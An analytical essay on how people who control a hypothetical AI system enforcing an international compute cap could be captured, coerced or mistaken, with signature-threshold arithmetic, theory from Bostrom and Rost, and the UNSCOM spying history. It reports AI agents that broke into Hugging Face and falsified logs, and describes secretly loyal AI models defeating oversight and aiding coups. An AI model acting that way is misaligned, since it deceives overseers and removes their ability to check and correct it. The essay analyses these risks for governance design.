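# Capture, coercion and error in human control of AI systems that enforce international restrictions

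## How an AI system could enforce an international restriction, and where people control it

States could one day give an AI system part of the job of enforcing an international agreement. Others would then have a reason to bribe, threaten or deceive the people who can direct the system, change it or switch it off. This is still mostly hypothetical. In December 2026, no treaty capped the training of AI models, and no known AI system enforced such a cap. But governments have begun to discuss limits, and a system's weak points are easier to fix before anyone builds it.

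An international restriction is a limit that states accept on their own conduct or on the conduct of companies under their jurisdiction. Older restrictions cover nuclear material and chemical weapons. For AI, one possible restriction is a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a single model. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors can find and count the chips more easily than they can find software.

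Verification means establishing whether a party complies with a restriction, and enforcement means making it comply. Most arms agreements separate the two, so that inspectors measure and report, and governments decide how to respond. From here on, an "enforcing system" means an AI system, together with the hardware and procedures around it, that both detects breaches of a restriction and helps to stop them. A "controller" is any person, state, agency or supplier able to change, direct, trigger or block that system. This definition is broad so that it includes people and firms a treaty might not name, such as the engineer who updates the model or the firm that makes a power meter.

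Controllers can fail through capture, coercion or error. A captured controller comes to serve one party's interests instead of the agreement's purpose. A coerced controller acts under threat, though its own aims have not changed. Error occurs when an honest controller or a faulty system enforces wrongly or fails to enforce. These failures can look the same from outside. When an official refuses to sign an order, for example, observers may be unable to tell whether the reason was money, fear or a misread report. But the failures need different remedies. Good evidence will correct an honest mistake but won't change a bribed official's decision. A secret ballot protects a frightened official from reprisal, but it also conceals how a bribed official voted.

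### An invented case

Suppose five states, A to E, sign a treaty that caps the size of AI training runs. Together they host 10,000 computing clusters, each a group of chips wired together to work on one computation, and an AI system monitors them all. Ten clusters are in breach, but nobody knows which. Every chip contains a small circuit that can slow or stop it when a valid signed order arrives. Each state holds one of the cryptographic keys, which are secret numbers used to produce the signatures, and the treaty's drafters choose how many of the five states must sign an order. The treaty also sets up an inspectorate, an international staff that collects and judges the evidence.

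Each keyholder in this case could also be accused of a violation. If the system flags a cluster in state C, state C has a say in whether to act against that cluster.

### From the rule to the chip

People must write the rule before any sensor can check compliance with it. The treaty might cap the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A technical committee must then settle whether two half-size runs count as one when a developer merges the results, and whether further training of a finished model counts at all. Capture at this stage takes the form of an exemption. A delegation argues for a definition that leaves out its own companies' method, and the loophole then applies to all 10,000 clusters without anyone breaking a rule. A state that depends on a larger neighbour for its chips may be coerced into voting for the same exemption while thinking it a bad one. Errors tend to emerge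 as the rule ages. Developers learn to get the same capability from less computation, so a cap that made sense when the treaty was signed lets through the runs that its drafters wanted to stop.

The system might draw on electricity meters, network traffic, satellite images, and logs that the chips produce about their own use. Much of this data comes from the owner of the cluster, who is also the party being checked. A company that wants to hide a run can report false readings. A technician at the same company may want to report true readings and change them only because the security service of state C has pressured them. The difference matters to the inspectorate because the technician might talk if there were a safe way to do so. Accidental faults can affect many clusters at once. If 500 clusters use the same model of meter and a software update breaks it, all 500 will give wrong readings.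 Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several components that were supposed to be independent.

In the judgement stage, a model uses the data to score each cluster, and scores above a threshold raise alarms. The model's developers and the inspectorate staff who confirm or dismiss the alarms control this step. A captured developer could train the model to always give a low score to some pattern of activity, and nothing visible would change. The staff face more ordinary pressure, since a government can threaten them or their families, or threaten to stop paying its share of the inspectorate's budget.

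Error may be the larger problem here, because breaches are so rare. Suppose the system flags nine of the ten clusters in breach and only 1 per cent of the 9,990 that comply. The inspectorate then receives nine true alarms and about 100 false ones, so roughly one alarm in twelve is real. The staff who must sort these alarms are liable to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated judgement without enough independent checking.

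The AI system could also misbehave in ways that a broken meter cannot. VOA, the US government-funded broadcaster, relays a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Those agents were not enforcing anything, but the incident is relevant to the design because an inspectorate that checks an AI system using the system's own records needs some assurance that the system cannot alter them.

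The keyholders control authorisation. They are few and publicly known, which makes them the natural target for pressure. State A might offer state D a trade deal for refusing to sign, or threaten to cut off its gas if it signs. It might also bribe or threaten the official in D who physically holds the key, who could then withhold D's signature even if D's government still supports the treaty. Adding keyholders protects less against error than one might expect. If all five governments rely on the same summary from the same inspectorate, requiring five signatures is no better than requiring one at catching a mistake in that summary.

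In the last step, the chip acts on the order. Operators, the people who run the data centre and its network, can pass the order to the hardware or block it by cutting the cable. The hardware maker decided years earlier how the chip would respond. A captured maker could ship a batch of chips that ignores orders, or leave a hidden way to issue false ones, and its home government could use the law to compel it to do either. A mistake in the address list could stop the wrong cluster, perhaps one that a hospital relies on.

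The five states could therefore share the keys fairly and still depend on one company for the model and another for the chips. Unlike a keyholder's refusal, which affects one order and leaves a trace, a change to the model or the chip design can affect every order without being noticed.

### Two opposite ways to fail

Wrongful enforcement restricts a cluster that is complying. Wrongful blocking stops the system from acting on a real breach, whether someone refuses to sign, cuts a cable or delays action until the training run finishes. Safeguards against one often make the other more likely.

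In the invented case with 109 alarms, suppose that skilled human reviewers dismiss 90 of the 100 false alarms but also three of the nine true ones. Wrongful restrictions fall from 100 to ten, while missed breaches rise from one to four. Most people would accept that trade-off, even though the system still restricts ten compliant clusters along with the six in breach. A further round of review would again reduce wrongful restrictions and let more breaches escape. Requiring all five states to sign with their keys involves a similar trade-off, because it protects each state against a plot by the other four but also lets any state block action against its own violation.

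The design must also settle what happens when the controllers cannot agree. In the invented case, the chips run until an order stops them, so a controller who refuses to sign helps the violator. A designer could instead give every chip a permit that expires each month unless the keyholders renew it. Refusal would then shut down clusters that have done nothing wrong, and a hostile state with a key could harm other states by refusing to renew. The default on lapse is what happens when an authorisation expires and the controllers have not agreed on a new one. The choice of default determines which of these failures a deadlock causes.

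An enforcing system's operating record would probably be more complete for wrongful restrictions than for wrongful blocking. The owner of a wrongly restricted cluster will complain and supply documents, but the owner of a cluster that escaped restriction through wrongful blocking has good reason to keep quiet.

### What exists in December 2026

No agreement between governments on AI comes close to this. The nearest bilateral arrangement dates from late September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) compares the two governments' announcements. Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in or by November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The American announcement uses the Trump administration's name for AI, "super intelligence"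 or SI.

War on the Rocks (2026) points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of verification or enforcement. It classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. Such measures can be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. But a hotline does not limit anyone's training runs, and a party can easily abandon it.

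The AI channel also lacks some of what a hotline needs. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article, notes that both sides in 1963 knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas Washington and Beijing share no definition of an AI incident. As late as 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. The company reports and the threshold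 correspond to the early links of the enforcement chain, a data supply and a rule, and the two governments have yet to show that they have built these for a hotline.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, which is much less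 specific than Bessent's version. This understanding, too, lacks verification and enforcement, and its wording is known only from the US side.

The working-level exchange promised for November was a separate event. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave its date as 27 November and said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had chaired the first round in September. An opinion article of 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the exchange as scheduled. Neither the meeting nor any result from it has been confirmed. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Bessent had earlier said that he expected the two sides to compare practices for testing advanced models before release. Even if they did, the exchange would not have created inspectors or a power to stop a training run.

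A larger group of states asked for more on 21 September, when the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). "Frontier" models are the most advanced ones. The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, though *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries a day later. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

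The Call thus lists verification as something to explore and does not mention enforcement against a state. The statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. An institution without the United States and China could hardly enforce a cap on training, since those two countries lead AI development.

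American policy on a binding limit is unclear. After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). In September he had told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

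National export law already restricts access to computing power. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This restriction has legal force, but it is not an international agreement. The US government writes the rule and decides who gets a licence, and China has no control over either.

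## What theory says about shared authority over enforcement

An international restriction, unlike a national export law, would need a body that can bind several governments, including powerful ones. Writers on catastrophic risk disagree about whether such a body would protect people or endanger them.

### The case for a strong enforcer, and the danger in having one

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups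 from doing highly illegal things, states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves, and motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Suppose anyone could destroy a city with household materials. Some people do not fear punishment, so the police would have to stop almost everyone who tried. Now suppose a new weapon gives victory to whichever state strikes first. The states themselves are then the danger, so better policing at home would not help, and only a body able to bind them could remove the danger. Bostrom sees a similar problem in a race to build superintelligent AI, where a leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the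 lead to someone who takes greater risks.

He also argues against waiting for an emergency. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A new technology might leave far less time to negotiate.

The problem that a cap on AI training addresses is much more like a race between states than like an individual who can destroy a city. Bostrom's argument therefore supports a body that can bind governments and inspect data centres. It gives little support to monitoring everyone, which he illustrates with a compulsory device worn around the neck that streams video and audio to AI classifiers.

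Bostrom states the main objection himself. A global institution that can impose its will on any nation creates a "single point of failure", because an ideology or interest group that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Writing on Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more, and he warned that uniting the world against catastrophe could be the greater threat. He admitted that the number involved guesswork, and it covers every route to such a government. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, accepts that the world may need monitoring and enforcement regimes. It worries that totalitarian actors could capture the power these regimes centralise, though it does not think this particularly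 likely.

A repressive enforcer could also radicalise people and so add to the danger it was meant to contain. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the people who would want to destroy civilisation. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is not evidence of how common such radicalisation is.

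How much these worries apply to a computing cap depends on what its enforcer can do. A body that can only slow or stop chips is less useful to a tyrant than a world police force. But the chip-limiting body would still be worth capturing, because whoever controlled it could decide which countries train advanced AI.

Bostrom replies that a surveillance project started in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one started in a crisis. He adds that designers could build the system so that it cannot operate without permission from several independent stakeholders. He leaves open how likely this is to work in practice. A simple probability calculation shows what requiring several permissions could achieve, and how much that depends on the stakeholders being independent.

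### What each extra signature buys

Suppose that each of the five keyholding states in the invented case has a 0.1 chance of being captured at the time of a given decision, independently of the others, and that all captured keyholders want the same thing. The 0.1 is only for illustration.

If each of five keyholders has an independent 0.1 chance of being captured, the risk depends on how many must agree to stop a cluster. Under a 1-of-5 rule, any one captured keyholder can stop a compliant cluster, and the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. Under a 5-of-5 rule, an attacker must capture all five, and the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001.

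Under a 3-of-5 rule, the probability that at least three keyholders are captured is about 0.0086, or less than one in a hundred. There are ten ways to choose exactly three keyholders from five, each with a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.00081, which makes 0.0081 in total. Exactly four captures add 0.00045 and five add 0.00001.

Captured keyholders can also do harm by refusing to sign. An order that needs k of n signatures fails if at least n − k + 1 keyholders refuse, because fewer than k are then left to sign. The smallest group that can block an order therefore has three members under a 3-of-5 rule and one under a 5-of-5 rule.

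| Signatures needed | Blocking group | Chance that captured keyholders alone can authorise wrongful action | Chance that they can block rightful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.081 | 0.00046 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.00046 | 0.081 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

The number of keyholders needed to authorise an order and the number needed to block it always add up to n + 1, which is six when there are five keyholders. A threshold that makes one kind of abuse harder therefore makes the other easier. Under the 3-of-5 rule, authorising and blocking each take three keyholders. That is sensible if wrongful restriction and wrongful blocking do about the same harm, but treaty members who fear a missed breach far more than a wrongful shutdown might prefer 2-of-5.

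Nuclear forces face a similar conflict. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan describes a demand that American nuclear forces always be effective, even after a catastrophic attack, and never detonate by accident or be used without authorisation. He concludes that during the Cold War the military met this demand less successfully than people knew, but better than they should have expected. He attributes the failures to the inherent limits of organisations rather than incompetence.

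The table understates the chance of a blocked order under the 3-of-5 rule when one of the keyholders is the accused. State C will refuse to act against its own cluster whatever the evidence, so three of the other four must sign, and two captured keyholders among those four can block the order. The chance of that is 0.052, about six times the figure in the table. Removing C's vote changes nothing unless the treaty also lowers the number of signatures required. If two of the remaining four are enough, the chance of blocking falls to 0.0037, but the chance of wrongful authorisation rises to 0.052.

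The table also assumes that chips run until an order stops them. If chips instead need permits that expire, the figures in the last two columns swap places, because refusing to sign then restricts a cluster and signing keeps it running.

### When one event captures everyone

Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance that a single event captures all five keyholders. For example, all five states might have bought their key-storage devices from one supplier that left a hidden way in. The earlier arithmetic applies in the other 98 per cent of cases. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance of wrongful authorisation becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086, or about 0.028, more than three times the earlier figure. Under a 5-of-5 rule, the chance rises by a much larger factor, from 0.00001 to about 0.02.

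Adding keyholders does little about this. With nine keyholders and a 5-of-9 rule, the probability that independent captures succeed is only 0.0009, but the common-cause failure keeps the total at about 0.021. Keeping the original five and halving the chance of the common-cause failure lowers the total to 0.018. Even a thousand keyholders could not bring the total below 0.02 if the same event captured them all. The drafters would gain more by giving the five states different suppliers and sources of information than by adding four states that rely on the same ones as the first five.

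In his notes, Bostrom writes that the leaders of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's "nuclear briefcases". Having three devices did not protect against one group seizing power.

Deliberate attacks also make captures less independent. A state that wants to block an order under a 3-of-5 rule gains nothing from capturing one or two keyholders, so it will target either none or the three that depend on it most. The calculation above treats capture as random, so it probably understates the risk from a rich and determined attacker. Adding keyholders still helps somewhat, because an attacker who must approach more people runs a greater risk that one of them reports it.

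### Staff who can refuse an order

Besides the keyholders, analysts can stop a wrongful order by disputing the evidence, and technicians can stop it by declining to carry it out. This protection disappears if AI systems take over their work, which is a central concern of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize a state. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to do what they ask, and throughout history leaders have been limited because such people were reluctant to follow illegal or unethical orders. A leader who can replace them with AI no longer needs their agreement.

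Forethought distinguishes two ways the replacements could serve the wrong person. Singular loyalty means that AI systems obey one person or a small group, and it can be open. For instance, a head of state might insist that military AI follow his orders as commander-in-chief, while its designers never decide what it should do if an order is illegal. Secret loyalty means that a system appears to serve its institution while working for someone else, as a human spy does. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at the company that builds the model. A secretly loyal system could pass that loyalty on to successors it helps build.

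Suppose that an inspectorate replaces 200 analysts with copies of one model that is openly loyal to the inspectorate's director. The director can then shape the evidence that reaches the keyholders, and five states may sign a wrongful order in good faith. If the model were instead secretly loyal to its developer, the developer could do the same without the director's knowledge. If the states also use that model to check the inspectorate's work, capturing that one model corrupts both the evidence and the check on it.

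However, each of those 200 analysts could have taken a bribe to dismiss a true alarm, and a model has no family for a security service to threaten. Whether the inspectorate is safer without the analysts depends on how well outsiders can examine the model. In April 2025, Forethought judged that a developer would find it very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model unnoticed, and that the deception researchers had trained into models was basic and easy to discover. But its analysis concerns AI much more capable than the systems of that time. The Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents tried to falsify logs, is a reason to doubt that deception will stay easy to spot, though it is not evidence of a planted loyalty.

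Forethought's remedies for military AI include requiring several officials to approve an order, using AI from several independent projects to develop the systems, and giving auditors access to a model's internals and training data. It also wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law, so that they would refuse some of the orders that human staff would once have refused. But it concedes that nobody knows how a system should behave when authorities disagree about what the law is. Treaty members often disagree about what their treaty means, so a system enforcing one would often face this problem.

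### Honest mistakes

The classic result on honest error in groups is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. It assumes that each member of a group answers a yes-or-no question, that each is right with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, a majority is less likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches zero as the group grows.

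With p at 0.8, a majority vote among five keyholders is right 94 per cent of the time, and among nine, 98 per cent. With p at 0.4, the figures are 32 and 27 per cent. It is quite possible for p to be below one half in this setting. In the invented case, only about one alarm in twelve was real, so keyholders inclined to believe alarms would be wrong about most of them.

Independence here means that, for a given true answer, one member's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. Keyholders who read the same summary from the inspectorate are not independent in this sense. Suppose the summary misleads all of them one time in ten, and otherwise they judge independently with p at 0.8. A majority of five keyholders is then right 85 per cent of the time, and adding more keyholders cannot raise this above 90 per cent. The theorem also assumes that members vote for what they believe, so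 it does not cover a keyholder who knows that an order is justified but refuses to sign because of a threat.

Rules other than majority voting handle honest error less well. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", which arises when actors share the same goals but judge the evidence differently and any of them can act alone. As their number grows, it becomes almost certain that someone will take even a very unwise action. If any one of five honest keyholders can approve an order, and each has a 0.2 chance of wrongly doing so, the chance of a wrongful approval is 0.67. If all five must sign, and each has a 0.2 chance of wrongly refusing, the chance of blocking a justified order is also 0.67. The 3-of-5 rule keeps the chance of either error at about 0.06.

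All these calculations assume that a new member leaves the behaviour of the others unchanged. In security work that can be false. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites, and Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. He gave three reasons:

- Common-mode error is the security version of a common-cause failure. A new guard who secretly works for the attackers, for example, may be able to disable the defences that the other guards rely on.
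- Social shirking happens when people take less care because they expect a colleague to catch their mistakes. The fifth keyholder may sign without reading because four others have signed.
- Overcompensation means taking bigger risks because the safeguards seem strong. Treaty members might let an enforcing system act on weaker evidence once nine states have to approve each order.

Shirking alone could cancel the benefit of a larger group. If expanding from five keyholders to nine makes each one less careful, so that their individual chance of being right falls from 0.8 to 0.7, a majority of the nine will be right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the original five.

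*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's reasoning by simulating a simple security system and adding guards to it. The results supported two of the three hypotheses, including common-mode error. The simulation shows that extra guards can backfire under plausible assumptions, but not how often they do at real sites.

### An enforcer that its overseers cannot follow

Shared keys are useful only if the keyholders can tell a rightful order from a wrongful one. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers what happens when an AI system is so much more capable than its overseers that they cannot tell the difference. Rost calls the arrangement bounded superintelligent authority and defines it by five features. The system far exceeds any human or human institution in many areas relevant to governing. A constitution confines it to a specified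 domain, such as treaty verification. Lower levels of government keep full authority over everything else. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the system. They must also reauthorise it periodically.

Rost then sets six conditions for acceptable authority and treats failure on any one of them as enough to reject a proposal.

| Condition | What it requires | Rost's view of the obstacle |
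|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for its decisions | Needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can see what it does, demand justification and impose sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can contest its decisions, so it has no unchecked power over them | Needs new political theory |
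| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot, within firm limits | Better institutions might solve it |
| Resilience | Its failure does not bring down everything else | Better institutions might solve it |

He assumes a system that at least tries to carry out its mandate, and he still finds structural failures in legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience. On legitimacy, he distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning they could not follow even with full access. Engineers may be able to fix the first problem, but fixing the second by limiting the system to arguments humans understand would remove any advantage it gets from thoughts they cannot have.

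Rost's most useful point for shared control is that checks can fail together. One check can often make up for weakness in another. For example, a central bank may be opaque about its reasoning but still answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders. With a superintelligent system, every check depends on the overseers' ability to judge its work, so losing that ability weakens all the checks at once. For keyholders who share control, this loss acts as a common-cause failure, in which their judgement fails together for the same reason.

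Critics could say that the result is built into the test. The six conditions come largely from democratic and republican theory, which assumes that citizens can understand and contest what their rulers do, so a system defined as beyond human understanding was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely meet the accountability condition, while secret sentencing software partly fails the legitimacy condition. This shows that the conditions can distinguish between human institutions, but it only partly answers the objection, because Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the system well enough to sustain the usual checks. It is therefore partly true by definition that those checks fail under a radical gap. His account of which checks fail together, and why, is more informative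 than his conclusion that the system fails the conditions.

The requirement to pass all six conditions is also very strict, and Rost accepts that existing institutions do not meet them perfectly. A government deciding whether to support an enforcing system would compare it with the alternatives, which include human inspectors, who can be bribed, and, on Bostrom's argument, a race with no enforcement. Rost also analyses only a single system, but grants that several systems checking one another might ease the problems of resilience and domination. These systems would need to come from independent developers, because otherwise they could all share a secret loyalty and fail to check one another.

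A computing cap may not need such a capable enforcer. Inspectors can count chips and read electricity meters without understanding how a model reached its score. Rost suggests restricting a superintelligent system to areas where people can judge it by outcomes. Inspectors could check alarms this way by visiting the flagged clusters, but missed breaches are harder to find. In the invented case, the one missed breach is among 9,891 unflagged clusters, and inspectors who visited 500 of them at random would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding it.

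## Arms inspectorates that were infiltrated, pressured or overruled

Sending inspectors to check an alarm helps only if the inspectors serve the agreement that sent them. Over decades of weapons inspections, governments have spied through inspectorates, removed their leaders and gone to war before the inspectors had finished. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) is an unusually well-documented case. The UN Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, handled the nuclear part of the job.

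### UNSCOM's borrowed staff and equipment

UNSCOM borrowed most of its people and much of its equipment, according to *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996), which draws on Tucker's own service as an inspector. Governments lent hundreds of weapons experts, often from national defence laboratories, for two weeks or more at a time. They were told not to take orders from any government, but Tucker thought national interests still influenced the thinking of many. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane, flew it where UNSCOM asked and handed over the film. It shared satellite photographs more sparingly, and UNSCOM's analysts could not keep them.

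One reason for this borrowing was that the UN lacked specialists. Scott Ritter, an American inspector and former Marine intelligence officer, pointed out in the Frontline television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that the UN had nobody who could read U-2 photographs. People with that skill work for governments. The inspections also produced good results. According to a Security Council panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim, UNSCOM destroyed or otherwise accounted for 817 of the 819 longer-range missiles that Iraq had imported, and it supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) lists the other results.

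Iraq also infiltrated the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). Its agents bugged hotel rooms and offices, tapped telephones and placed spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad organisation. After 1992, inspectors who arrived unannounced repeatedly found that someone had cleaned the site beforehand. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law of President Saddam Hussein and director of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. According to a *Der Spiegel* story cited by Tucker, when Kamel met Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, he recognised Ekeus's interpreter as a spy he had planted himself. If this is right, UNSCOM's own security had missed the spy. Tucker blames a UN culture of open exchange, in which precautions such as restricted documents and secure rooms came late.

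### The eavesdropping that UNSCOM approved

Kamel also revealed how much Iraq was still hiding, and UNSCOM began listening in on the units that moved the weapons. A Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, describes the programme. Ritter proposed in 1995 that Israel supply commercial radio scanners for inspectors to carry, and Ekeus approved the missions in 1996. The inspectors recorded coded Iraqi radio traffic but could not decode it, so they sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States. The transcripts came back too late to catch a lorry on the move, but they showed Iraq's methods of concealment.

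The units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who monitored those frequencies to find weapons would therefore also learn about his protection. Ekeus said he told Security Council members about this overlap in early 1997.

In March 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping. American officials said that the portable scanners put inspectors' lives at risk if Iraqis found them. Automated receivers replaced the scanners. They selected the frequencies that interested the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic eavesdropping service, and relayed the traffic to its headquarters by satellite. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA gave UNSCOM only parts of them. The United States allowed only two people at UNSCOM to see these: Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus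 in 1997, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer.

UNSCOM had approved the original programme, but control had passed to the United States, which now collected the signals, decoded them and decided which were relevant. American officials said that they passed on everything UNSCOM needed and kept the rest, but UNSCOM could not check this. Some of its officials grew so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to inspect the raw material at NSA headquarters. A better safeguard would have been for UNSCOM to keep its own copy of every recording and have a second country decode a sample.

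The US government's public account changed within days. On 5 January 1999 a White House spokesman would not comment on intelligence matters. On 6 January, as Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, officials acknowledged receiving intelligence through the inspectors but called it a by-product of their work. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, said that the United States had never worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". His denial did not cover how the United States used information collected for another purpose. By 8 January officials had confirmed the radio monitoring. They argued that the Security Council had told all states to help UNSCOM, and that the material they kept had been of little use against the Iraqi government.

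In *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), Ekeus said that inspectors had to sign a contract promising never to reveal their findings to their governments. Yet a senior American official told reporters that the United States debriefed its people after they served. An inspector whose salary and career depend on a government will find it hard to refuse that government's questions.

### The antennas hidden in the camera relays

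Gellman (1999) revealed a second eavesdropping operation in the Washington Post on 2 March 1999, drawing on documents and unnamed American government employees. UNSCOM had begun monitoring Iraqi factories and laboratories with video cameras in 1993. For the first three years, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, a chain of radio relay stations sent the video to Baghdad almost live.

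The United States supplied the technicians who built and maintained the relays. According to Gellman, they were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the stations to pick up Iraqi military communications. The Iraqi army sent much of its traffic by microwave, in narrow hilltop-to-hilltop beams that aircraft and satellites struggle to intercept. A relay station near one of those beams was well placed to intercept it, and UNSCOM's cameras gave the Americans a reason to put one there.

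The antennas collected ordinary army communications, which had almost nothing to do with banned weapons. One inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps. An American official said Washington wanted a source that did not depend on a multinational body that might stop operating. Officials had considered the risk that discovery would discredit arms inspections, and accepted it because they thought discovery was unlikely.

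UNSCOM's technical staff detected bursts of radio from the ground whenever a U-2 passed overhead, but could not trace them. An Iranian agent in Baghdad reported to Tehran that the Americans seemed to be running an eavesdropping operation from the UN's headquarters there. Britain intercepted his message and asked the NSA about it in May 1997, but the NSA did not explain. The agent had therefore guessed at the operation within about 14 months of the relays starting up, while the public and most of UNSCOM learned of it after three years.

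According to Gellman, neither Ekeus nor Butler knew, although the CIA had told Duelfer so that headquarters staff would not get in the way. James Moore, UNSCOM's director of operations, clashed repeatedly with the engineer who designed the relays, who disclosed very little about his work. Moore was a US Air Force colonel, and Washington eventually recalled him, though the quarrel may or may not have been the reason. Staff who can refuse or object offer weak protection when the state they might obstruct can recall them.

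The camera system had sensors to detect tampering, according to a CIA report summarised in Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections*. Such sensors can catch an Iraqi official who opens a camera, but not a technician who installs it with an extra part inside. UNSCOM never had engineers from another country examine the finished equipment. A company that makes control circuits for AI chips would be in much the same position as the technicians who built the relays.

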